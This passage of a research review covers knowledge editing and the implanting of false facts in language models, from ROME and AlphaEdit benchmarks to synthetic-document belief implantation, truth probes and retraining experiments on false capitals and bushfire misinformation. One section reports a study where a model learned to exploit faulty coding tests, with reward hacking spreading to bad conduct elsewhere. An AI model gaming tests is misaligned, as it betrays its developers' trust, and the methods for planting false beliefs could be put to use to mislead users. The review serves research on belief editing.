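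In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and made a more useful comparison, between weight editing and a retrieval system, which finds the relevant new fact in a store of text and adds it to the prompt. They edited Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, using facts from the zsRE dataset. Their downstream questions cover aliases, reversed relations and chains of facts.

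| Llama 3.1, after all the edits | Direct questions (percent correct) | Downstream questions (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 8.6 |
| Retrieval | 84.4 | 46.4 |

The retrieval system usually had the new fact in the prompt but missed more than half of the downstream questions. Many of them were probably hard for other reasons, such as a connecting fact the model didn't know. A fair target for an editing method on this test is therefore closer to 46 percent than to 100. AlphaEdit falls 38 points short of 46 percent, and its lower score on the direct questions explains only a small part of that gap.

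The gap also appeared when Ren and colleagues made one edit at a time. Models edited with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit answered 79 to 83 percent of the direct questions correctly, but only 9 to 13 percent of the downstream ones. An edited model can often state a new fact that it can't use, and the difficulty of the questions explains only part of the problem. These accuracy scores don't show how many of the wrong answers were the model's old answers.

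### Correcting errors that a model really makes

Most of the edits described so far replaced a truth with a falsehood. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested corrections of real errors, which is closer to a person reading a retraction. They point out that older datasets don't check whether a model was wrong before the edit. The seven-billion-weight Llama 2 already answered between 37 and 61 percent of the questions in three common datasets correctly.

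Their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, starts with 143,557 Wikidata facts on 26 topics. The researchers removed questions with more than one right answer, asked three models the rest, and kept the ones each model got wrong. This left between 12,600 and 14,400 errors per model, from which they sampled about 2,000. In one example, a model names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist when the answer should be Jakub Pachocki. After the correction, the model should also change its answer about where the chief scientist was born from Russia to Poland.

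Correcting these errors proved harder than the older datasets suggested. One form of fine-tuning had scored close to 100 percent on those datasets but corrected only about 60 percent of the errors in Llama 2 and Mistral. The two methods that leave the original weights unchanged, in-context editing and GRACE, did best on the direct questions. But on differently worded questions about the same facts, models with GRACE, which stores corrections in a separate lookup table, did worse than unedited ones.

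The downstream questions chained up to six facts. The unedited models got some of them right despite having the underlying fact wrong, perhaps because they had memorized the longer answers. Most editing methods lowered the models' scores. Only in-context editing raised them, and the improvement was small.

Old errors can't explain why the edited model scored lower than the unedited one, which had the same errors at full strength. The edits must have disrupted something else, such as the memorized answers or the connections between facts. Old errors may also have returned in some cases, but the benchmark can't show this because it only measures whether an answer is right.

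Many of the errors may also have been guesses, since the models answered some rephrased versions of the same questions correctly before any edit. Someone who guesses wrong twice may never have believed the wrong answer, unlike a reader who accepted a false report about a fire. HalluEditBench is therefore a good test of whether editing fixes wrong answers, but a weaker test of whether a falsehood the model had firmly learned survives correction.

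### Recovering the old fact through related questions

Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, set out to measure how much of the old fact remains. In their main example, they used AlphaEdit to make Llama 3 name Ilvermorny instead of Hogwarts as Harry Potter's school. They then asked a series of separate questions whose answers lead back to Hogwarts:

1. Who were Harry Potter's schoolmates? (Ron Weasley)
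2. Which house is Ron Weasley in? (Gryffindor)
3. Which school does Gryffindor belong to? (Hogwarts)

Their metric, indirect fact recovery, compares how likely the model is to give all of these original answers before and after the edit. For each chain, R is the product of the probabilities of the original answers before the edit, and R′ is the same product afterwards. With n as the number of questions in the chain, the score is a weighted average over all chains:

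IFR = Σ [(R′ / R) / √n] ÷ Σ [1 / √n]

Dividing by √n gives shorter chains more weight. The calculation leaves out any chain for which R is zero.

Baser and colleagues assign illustrative probabilities to the three questions above. Before the edit, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90, so R is about 0.69. Afterwards, they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, so R′ is about 0.48. Because there is only one chain, the weights cancel. The score is 0.48 / 0.69, or about 0.70, which means the chain leading back to Hogwarts is about 70 percent as reliable as it was before the edit.

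The researchers found 100 chains from Harry Potter to Hogwarts and asked each question five times. Although the edit passed the usual test for a successful edit, 80 chains still led to Hogwarts at least some of the time.

| Questions in the chain | Indirect fact recovery | Chains still leading to Hogwarts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.200 | 1 of 1 |
| Two | 0.814 | 14 of 20 |
| Three | 0.736 | 23 of 30 |
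| Four | 0.484 | 30 of 35 |
| Five | 0.402 | 12 of 14 |

Baser and colleagues report an overall score of 0.780, but applying the formula to the breakdown in their table gives about 0.63. Even the lower score is a lot of recovery for an edit that seemed to have worked.

However, the metric doesn't show that the model reasons from the old fact. The edit changed only Harry's school. Ron Weasley is still in Gryffindor, and Gryffindor still belongs to Hogwarts, so a good edit shouldn't change those two answers. The experimenter, rather than the model, also puts the three answers together. A reader of the fire story who fully accepts that the closet was empty still remembers the explosions, and someone else could use that memory to argue that there were gas cylinders. Similarly, a high score shows that the model still holds evidence for the old fact.

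An edit can also lower the recovery score by damaging other facts along the chain. Baser and colleagues therefore measured preservation, which is how well the model keeps related facts about other subjects. ROME had the lowest recovery and the lowest preservation of the five weight-editing methods on all three models they tested. On Llama 3, it scored 0.134 for recovery and 0.685 for preservation, compared with 0.509 and 0.890 for AlphaEdit. Some of ROME's apparent success at removing the old fact probably comes from damage to other facts.

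In-context editing did not reliably stop the models from recovering the original fact either. Its recovery score was higher than that of any weight-editing method on Llama 3 (0.756) but lower than all of theirs on Qwen 2.5 (0.247). The Qwen scores are harder to interpret because the unedited model had answered only 81 percent of the questions correctly.

The full benchmark has 1,406 chains, but they seem to come from only 24 edits, because it contains 24 one-question chains and every success rate for direct questions is a multiple of 1/24 (for example, 0.958 is 23/24). Differences between methods could therefore depend on a few unusual facts.

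### Models that reason before they answer

*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the original tests of 12 editing methods and found that none had used a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Most of the tests had also relied on teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct earlier words of the answer and checks whether the model predicts the next one. A model tested this way never writes out any reasoning that could change its answer.

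Ren and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, let the models write freely. They edited a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. After single edits with AlphaEdit, it gave the new fact in answer to 43 percent of direct questions and answered 8.9 percent of downstream questions correctly. With ROME, the figures were 36 and 18 percent. Retrieval again did much better, at 85 percent on direct questions and 42 percent on downstream ones.

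General damage to the model probably doesn't explain AlphaEdit's low scores. The model averaged 53.1 percent on five sets of math problems after 100 AlphaEdit edits, compared with 53.5 percent before editing. After 100 ROME edits it scored zero, so its failures on edited facts at that point can't show whether the old facts survived.

Ren and colleagues report that the model's reasoning often goes back to outdated knowledge. Their four examples of the problems they found are all direct questions.

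| Question | New fact | What happens in the reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the father of Eteocles? | Dagobert | It starts with Dagobert, then treats Eteocles as a Frankish king | Clovis I |
| Who was the spouse of Atreus? | Darius III | It starts with Darius III, then recalls that Atreus was Greek | No verified spouse |
| In which constellation is Tau Herculis? | Hornax | It decides that Hornax is the name of the star | Hercules |
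| Who is Kanye West's child? | William Walker Scranton | It turns into a discussion of a film role | William Walker is a character played by West |

Only the Tau Herculis answer returns to the original fact. In Greek myth the father of Eteocles is Oedipus, so "Clovis I" matches neither the new fact nor the true one. It looks more like a product of the edit, since Dagobert was also a Frankish king. In the Atreus example, the model uses other stored information to reject the new fact but doesn't recover the old answer. Ren and colleagues don't count how often each outcome occurs, so the examples show that reasoning can undo an edit, but not how often it restores the old fact.

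The examples also complicate the earlier finding that a chain of thought helps. Writing out the steps can help a model combine a new fact with others, as GPT-J did after some ROME edits, but it can also expose a conflict between the new fact and the rest of the model's knowledge. The new facts here are false, so rejecting them is arguably good reasoning.

### When the old answer is in the picture

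*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take images as well as text, and separately counts the cases where a model returns to its old answer. In one example, the picture shows the central library of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, but the edit says the institution is Brasenose College, Oxford. The model recognizes the library, mentions the conflict and rejects the edit. Under teacher forcing, the same edit appears to succeed almost perfectly.

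For multi-hop questions, a second language model read each answer and its reasoning and recorded whether the edited model had used the new fact as an intermediate step or relied on the picture. Models edited with GRACE, LiveEdit or IKE, an in-context method, relied on the picture in more than 91 percent of cases and used the new fact in at most 0.4 percent. This happened even when the picture did not clearly contradict the edit. By contrast, when the picture and the edit conflicted, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL used the new fact 62.5 percent of the time and relied on the picture 26 percent of the time.

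These rates of return are much higher than the 10 to 32 percent of failures in RippleEdits, but here the model is also given a picture that supports the old information stored in its weights. The equivalent in the fire study would be to tell readers that the closet was empty while showing them a photograph of gas cylinders inside it. A reader who still blamed the cylinders would be relying on the photograph, so the answer would be little evidence of a lasting effect from the earlier claim.

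In some of the other failures, the edit damaged the format of the answers. Vision-R1, a reasoning model, normally puts its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. After a single edit by fine-tuning or by LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, none of its outputs had the right format. After LoRA edits, however, it still gave the new fact, with reasoning based on it, for 73 percent of questions that used a different photograph of the same subject and involved no strong conflict.

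The researchers conclude that models capable of reasoning are the ones that argue against an edit. They compared how often models accepted a new fact in the prompt when the image conflicted with it and when it did not. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that writes no reasoning, accepted the fact 92.3 percent of the time with a conflict and 99.7 percent without one. Vision-R1 accepted it 10.8 percent of the time with a conflict and 57.2 percent without one. But Qwen2.5-VL, which the researchers describe as having no built-in chain of thought, accepted it even less often, at 6.1 and 23.7 percent. Reasoning may help a model reject an edit, but these results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that newer models rely more on the image and their prior knowledge than LLaVA does.

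## Experiments that train a false fact in and follow it into decisions

Tian and Rizoiu taught the falsehood themselves so that they could compare the result with a matched control. They trained one copy of a model on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and a second copy on the same sentences with the true capitals. They trained a third copy on the true sentences with different random settings, to measure how much two truthfully trained copies differ by chance.

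For the two smallest models, the training text contained 465 true statements about the capital of each of 43 countries. For 11 of these countries, the researchers added 1,000 more statements each about the capital, false for the first copy and true for the other two. The first copy's training text therefore gave the false capitals about twice as often as the true ones for those countries.

### One board of Guess the Capital

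The researchers then used each copy's answers to play a game, Guess the Capital, which the training text never mentions. The board has eight city cards: the true capital, the false one from the training and six others. A fixed program asks the model seven questions, each about whether the capital is one of four cities from the board. The model never sees the whole board, and nothing in the questions indicates that its answers lead to a choice.

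This made-up board for France follows their rules. A 1 means that the question names the city.

| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin (false) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Madrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oslo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lima | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cairo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
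| Tokyo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model answers yes to questions 1, 3, 5 and 7 if its answers all fit Paris, which matches the Paris row, and to questions 2, 3, 6 and 7 if they all fit Berlin. The program picks the card whose row is closest to the model's answers. Any two rows differ in four places, so a single wrong answer never changes the choice.

Paris and Berlin differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6, and Berlin beats Paris outright only if the model follows Berlin on at least three of them. Suppose it follows Berlin on questions 1 and 2 and Paris on the rest. It then answers yes to questions 2, 3, 5 and 7, which is two answers away from each of Paris, Berlin and Cairo. The program breaks the tie in favor of the card that conflicts with the model's least confident answers, which could be Cairo. A model whose answers are split between Paris and Berlin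 can therefore end up with a city that its answers don't favor over either one.

The program doesn't wait for a written yes or no. It compares how likely the model is to continue the question with "true" or with "false", first for the four named cities (S) and then for the other four (S′). If ℓ is the log probability of "true" minus that of "false", the model's support for yes is

p = σ(½[ℓ(S) − ℓ(S′)])

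where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and anything from 0.5 up counts as yes. If ℓ is 3 for the group with Paris and 1 for the other group, p is σ(1), or about 0.73. The model leaned toward "true" both times, but the subtraction cancels that habit.

### What eight models chose

The direct test measures whether the model rates the true capital or the false one as more likely to complete a sentence about the country's capital. The table compares the results of this test with those of the game, in percent. Each pair of figures gives the truthfully trained copy first and the falsely trained copy second.

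| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Picks the false capital in the game | Picks the true capital in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
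| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

The false capital won 95.8 to 100 percent of the direct comparisons, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 points over the matched controls. The gap was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B, which chose the false capital almost every time when asked directly but the true one on 96 percent of boards. As in the editing benchmarks, direct answers matched the new fact, while most of what depended on the fact still matched the old one, which here was true.

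The true statements left in the training text may have helped the models retain the old fact. The researchers removed these statements in one run of each of the two smallest models. Still, only 4.2 and 1.5 percent of boards moved from the true capital to the false one, beyond the normal disagreement between truthfully trained copies.

The program's error correction explains part of the gap, since it can cancel one or two false answers. But on single questions that separated the two capitals, the falsely trained 0.5B model gave the answer that fit the false capital only 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent for truthfully trained copies. When the same model had to choose among eight named cities, it chose the false capital 94.5 percent of the time. So most of the drop comes from switching from completing a sentence with a city to judging a statement about a group of cities.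 Only the direct test closely resembles the training sentences.

Another test shows that a false capital can enter an answer when the model names the capital first. Tian and Rizoiu asked for the currency used in a country's capital. When asked only for the currency, one falsely trained copy of the 1.5B model answered "Chilean peso" for Chile. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 such questions to three falsely trained copies, the answer matched the false city 63 times when the model named the capital first and once when it did not. Only four prompts passed all the researchers' checks, so the test shows that this can happen, not how often. A model can also recall Chile's currency without using its capital.

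False training also caused errors beyond the false choices. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while its false choices rose by 10.3. Some of the other errors may be like the Cairo example. In the 0.5B model, accuracy fell from 68.7 to 54.7 percent on questions that separated the two capitals but rose slightly on questions that kept them together, as expected if both capitals influenced the model's choices. In a separate single run, Gemma got worse at both kinds of question, which suggests broader damage.

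A correct direct answer did not rule out an effect either. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5B model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the 1.5B model. The 0.5B model's preference for the true capital had nearly disappeared in these cases, which a test that records only the preferred answer cannot show.

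### Correcting the capitals

The correction experiment, the closest match to the fire study, used Qwen2.5-1.5B. This time the researchers replaced every true statement about 11 capitals with a false one, rotating the capitals among the countries. They then trained both the falsely trained copy and its truthfully trained counterpart on the true statements for 2,048 more steps. They trained other copies for the same number of steps on text that left those countries out. They ran the experiment three times, with different capitals each time.

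The corrected models' direct answers recovered, favoring the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of comparisons. But in the game they picked it on only 10.8 percent of boards, below the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing, while their identically corrected twins scored 88.4 percent. Before the correction, the falsely trained copies had still scored between 81 and 94 percent.

The correction mostly damaged the models' ability to answer these questions, and little of the failure looks like reasoning from the old falsehood. Such reasoning would have led the models to pick the false capitals, but they did so on only 25 of 825 boards, compared with about 103 expected from random guessing. They answered "true" about equally often whether the right answer was true (50.1 percent) or false (49.0 percent). When a question put the true and false capitals in the same group, the right answer was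 the same for either capital, yet the models got only 39.1 percent right, compared with 86.1 percent for the corrected twins.

The damage may be partly systematic, though. Guessing would get half of the same-group questions right and would land on the false capital four times as often as the models did. The models' results on both measures would make sense if the correction had taught them to reject any group containing the false capital, even when the true one was in it too. Tian and Rizoiu do not test this idea, and with only 33 countries, chance could account for some of the pattern.

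The correction also may not account for all of the loss. The researchers measured how much lower the copies scored after correction than after the same amount of background training. Across the three runs, this gap was 67.3, 27.3 and 72.4 points larger for the falsely trained copies than for the truthfully trained ones. In the run with the 27.3-point difference, the published ranges imply that the falsely trained copy scored no more than about 62 percent after background training alone, so some of its loss came from further training of any kind.

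A milder version of the experiment added the false statements to the true ones instead of replacing them. After correction, both the falsely and the truthfully trained copies preferred the true capital in 98.8 percent of direct comparisons, and the falsely trained copies' average score in the game fell only from 88.8 to 82.7 percent. They sometimes scored higher than their truthfully trained counterparts and sometimes lower. Several of those counterparts also got worse at the game, so it is unclear whether the falsehoods caused the drop.

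The falsehood did leave a trace in this version. The corrected models preferred the true capital much less strongly than their twins did. When told to use the false capital, they did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the twins. The false capital still rarely guided their choices on ordinary boards, where it accounted for 31 of their 143 errors, or 22 percent, compared with about 14 percent expected by chance.

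The collapse to 10.8 percent comes from three runs of one small model. The researchers had planned to test three models on three kinds of fact, but six of the nine combinations failed a test of basic competence at the game before any false training. In two of the remaining three, truthfully trained copies also fell below the required game score after correction, so only the Qwen model trained on capitals provides evidence about falsehoods. The severe and mild versions also differ in several ways, including how the researchers assigned the false capitals, so the results can't show which difference mattered.

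Correction removed the false answers themselves, but further training on other subjects did not. In the version that kept the true statements, 2,048 steps of training on text about other countries increased the number of prompts that produced a false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165. In single runs with Llama and Gemma, correction removed the false capitals, and they did not return during 512,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated training.

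### A number that faded and a story that stayed

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, they took legal action against 183 people over the fires but charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on passages from the posts, on corrected versions of the same passages, or on neutral text. The 100 passages made up less than 2 percent of the training text. They asked each model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts in each of three runs. The models trained on the posts wrote about arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 for those trained on neutral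 text. Thirteen of the 15 answers came from prompts that didn't mention arson.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. One briefing, for example, reported 13 arrests for arson. Someone checking only for the number 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To find out which part of the posts taught the story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately.

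| Number in the passages | Wording | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The model learned the false story from the wording alone, even when the correct number appeared beside it. Each row covers only 12 answers from three training runs, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the two wordings appeared in every run.

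The models trained on the posts also gave the number 183 less often later in training. Asked how many people faced charges for deliberately lit fires, they answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early point and in only 3 by the end. Most of the early replies of 183 turned into 133, so the models lost the exact figure but kept a large one. The researchers checked whether the number in each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true number is not above either limit, so a reply of 133 gets both checks wrong. Over the same period, wrong outcomes on these checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96.

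The posts did not cause all of that rise, because models trained on neutral text also drifted toward 133, and their wrong outcomes rose from 55 to 68. Models trained on the corrected posts ended with 48 wrong outcomes. The arson story is better evidence of a lasting effect than these numbers, because it almost never appeared in the neutral models' answers.

The models trained on the corrected posts had never seen the false ones, and the models trained on the false posts had not received a correction, so this result doesn't show that a falsehood keeps its influence after a correction. The models trained on the false posts drifted in the number they gave, as a person might forget whether a newspaper said 183 or 133. A person who forgets the figure hasn't learned that the story was wrong, and has no reason to stop repeating it. The closest thing to a retraction came at the end, when the researchers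 put the correct legal categories in the prompt. All 12 answers then left out the arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

### Twenty-four false facts

In the capital experiments, a thousand repeated sentences changed the direct answer but did not change most decisions. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a more thorough method could do better. They define belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from the model's original training. It has three parts: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether the fact holds up when challenged, and whether the model's internal activity looks the same as it does for true statements.

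They chose 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
| Event before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
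| Event after the data ended | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

They implanted each fact in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, in three ways: prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning. For prompting, another model wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description of the imagined world into single-sentence facts and edited those into the model. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fit the false account or the true one, and the researchers left out answers too vague to judge.

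Models given the false facts through prompting or training on synthetic documents used most of them in downstream tasks, though less reliably when the facts were egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit largely did not. One of the subtle false facts was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading program, the model trained on synthetic documents built this effect into the code and cited its imaginary discoverer. When asked which courses a finance degree should require, it recommended psychology and neuroscience because of the supposed effect. The prompted model did much the same. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave ordinary advice about price levels and courses without using the false claim.

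Only the false facts trained in through synthetic documents withstood challenges. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. Asked about the Kansas vote, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment. The model trained on documents still answered that it had passed by 52 to 48 percent. Over four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, document-trained models usually kept the false claim and often argued back.

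Training was less effective at implanting egregious falsehoods. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it, so the model still had access to the correct law.

Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the false facts either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and tried four ways of extending its reasoning, to up to about 1,200 tokens before it answered. None had a consistent effect, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. In one example, it noted that 350 degrees Fahrenheit is the common advice for baking a cake but then settled on the implanted 450. By contrast, the model that Ren and colleagues edited with AlphaEdit often undid the edit in its reasoning. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge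 that training may never have rewarded models for questioning what they hold to be true, so future models could behave differently.

Strong evidence in the prompt did weaken the false facts. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the document-trained models often accepted it. But unedited models accepted the false account just as readily when the search returned that, so the result probably reflects how much models defer to search results in general. It doesn't show that the implanted facts were shallow.

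### Probes for true and false

A model's answers alone can't show whether it treats a statement as true or has learned to answer as if it were, so Slocum and colleagues also used probes. These are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether the statement it is processing is true or false. They trained their standard probes on 200 ordinary statements, such as that a named airline is a company or that it is a plant, and then applied them to the implanted facts.

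After either prompting or document training, the probes classified most of the false claims as true and their true counterparts as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods. But the prompted model had dropped its false claims under pressure, so passing the probe test is not strong evidence that a new fact has replaced the old one.

In a harder test, the researchers used synthetic documents to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. Because the true facts also came from synthetic documents, a probe could not succeed just by recognizing that kind of text.

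This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all five events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before. The model had little or nothing to overwrite for the later events. The three earlier ones are stronger evidence because the original training text contradicted them. No simple signal that worked across topics could separate these new facts from real knowledge.

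The probe may have caught some false facts that the model did not reject internally. The researchers found that the probe relied partly on signs of normality, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so it may have been detecting how the documents presented the claim. It also responded to features that normally appear with hypothetical scenarios, which would fit the model storing the claim as something imagined.

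### When the old association returns

The belief depth study shows that new information can displace an old fact across many tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a case where an old association came back even though the model had passed this kind of test.

In reward hacking, a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, apparently because they associate cheating with bad conduct in general. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. On tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model described reward hacking favorably, applied the idea to related tasks and defended it when challenged.

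The researchers then trained the model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it learned to exploit. Its average score for bad conduct ended between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without having seen the documents. If the documents had replaced the old association, learning to cheat should not have made the model's behavior worse elsewhere. Adding an instruction to the prompt during the same training that presented cheating as acceptable did prevent the change.

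In another experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views previously unrelated to it, and models that learned to cheat adopted those views. So the documents could create an association but could not reliably override an existing one. The comparison with facts is imperfect because whether cheating is acceptable is a matter of values. The documents had also made the model behave somewhat worse on one test before it learned to cheat. Still, the result means that a model can pass a wide range of downstream tests while the old association continues to affect what it learns next.

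*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found that training a model on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of its answers to direct questions on those subjects, but not its behavior on downstream tasks. The study targeted broad attitudes, whereas Slocum and colleagues implanted specific claims. Instructions for baking a cake have to include an oven temperature, but few tasks require a model to take a position on the gig economy.

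Overwriting a fact thoroughly can also damage a model's other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger repeated many of the belief depth tests on Qwen3-8B, comparing models trained on documents about a single false fact with a model trained to accept whatever fact appeared in a tag in its prompt. The single-fact models were better at maintaining the false fact when a user pushed back, but they lost some of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. This damage would not have been apparent from three general tests, on which their scores barely changed.

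### Why the false capitals went less deep

Tian and Rizoiu found that false facts rarely affected models' decisions, while Slocum and colleagues found that they often did. The difference is most likely due to the training text. Tian and Rizoiu taught false capitals through five sentence patterns, repeated hundreds of times, while Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents that described a whole world in which the claim was true. Slocum and colleagues also found that varying the documents made little difference to direct answers but a large difference to answers to downstream questions. Both studies suggest that a model's direct answers are a poor guide to how widely it uses a new fact.

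The tests also differed. In the game, the program picks the false capital only after the model has followed it on several group questions, whereas a request for a cake recipe directly calls for an oven temperature. The judge in the belief depth study set vague answers aside, while the game counts every board. The Llama model that Slocum and colleagues used for most of their tests was also larger than any of the eight models in the game. We can't tell from the two studies how much each difference contributed.

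The difference that matters most for corrections is the training text. Tian and Rizoiu corrected their models with the same kind of short statement that had taught the falsehood. This restored the direct answers, but in the severe version it did not restore the decisions. More varied documents might have restored both. Slocum and colleagues used such documents to replace facts that the original training text supported with falsehoods, and a falsehood learned from a thousand sentences should be easier to displace because less text supports it. But they never trained a falsehood in and then tried to remove it. To test whether a thorough correction removes all of the falsehood's influence, researchers would have to train a falsely trained model and its truthfully trained twin on the same varied set of correcting documents, then compare their decisions.

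## Evidence from inside edited models

When a model edited to give France a new capital still says that the Seine runs through the capital, it may have reasoned from the old capital, or it may have learned separately that the Seine goes with France. Answers alone rarely show which happened, so some researchers examine the network's internal workings. These experiments can show that the weights still hold the old fact, that the model still uses it to answer other questions, or only that the network holds the new fact differently from facts it learned in training. Only the second finding shows that the old fact still influences the model's reasoning, and most of the experiments don't show it.

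### How a rank-one edit works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token (roughly, a word), it keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The ROME method rewrites one fact by changing a single weight matrix in one layer's MLP.

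That matrix, W, acts as a lookup table that takes in one list of numbers, the key k, and returns another, the value v, so that Wk = v. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that any matrix can serve as this kind of memory, then applies ROME to Mamba, a model with a different architecture from GPT.

Suppose editors want "The capital of France is" to continue with "London". They take three steps:

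1. They find the key for the subject, k*. The model reads "France" in several contexts, and the editors average the numbers that enter W at the last token of the name.
2. They find the value for the new object, v*. A search by gradient descent looks for the output of W that makes "London" most likely. The search also has to keep the model's predictions after neutral text such as "France is a" close to what they were.
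3. They change W so that k* produces v*.

Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *STEAM*, give the formula for the new matrix, Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here Wk* is the value that "France" produced before the edit, so v* − Wk* is the change needed. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the edit away from patterns that many other keys share. The symbol ᵀ means that a column of numbers is written as a row. The edit adds a column multiplied by a row, which gives a matrix of rank one.

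Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*, as intended. For any other key k, the result is

Ŵk = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The number s is the share of the change that reaches the other key. In a simplified case that ignores C, with two-number keys and k* = (1, 0), a similar key, (0.8, 0.6), receives 0.8 of the change, and an unrelated key, (0, 1), receives none.

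An edit has less effect when a question produces a different key, so a good edit to France's capital leaves Germany's alone but can also fail when a question about France is reworded. He and colleagues compared the keys that GPT-J computes for the same subject in an original prompt and a reworded one. Their similarity, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. The edit also leaves every other matrix in the model unchanged, so a later layer that can supply "Paris" by itself will continue to do so.

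The choice of layer matters for the same reason. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers, the new fact carried over best to other wordings when they edited the 18th. Edits to the attention weights in late layers made the model repeat the new statement by rote.

### Taking the edit out again

The formula adds a term to W and erases nothing, so anyone who knows that term can subtract it and recover the original matrix exactly. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed edits nearly as well without the original weights or any information about the edit.

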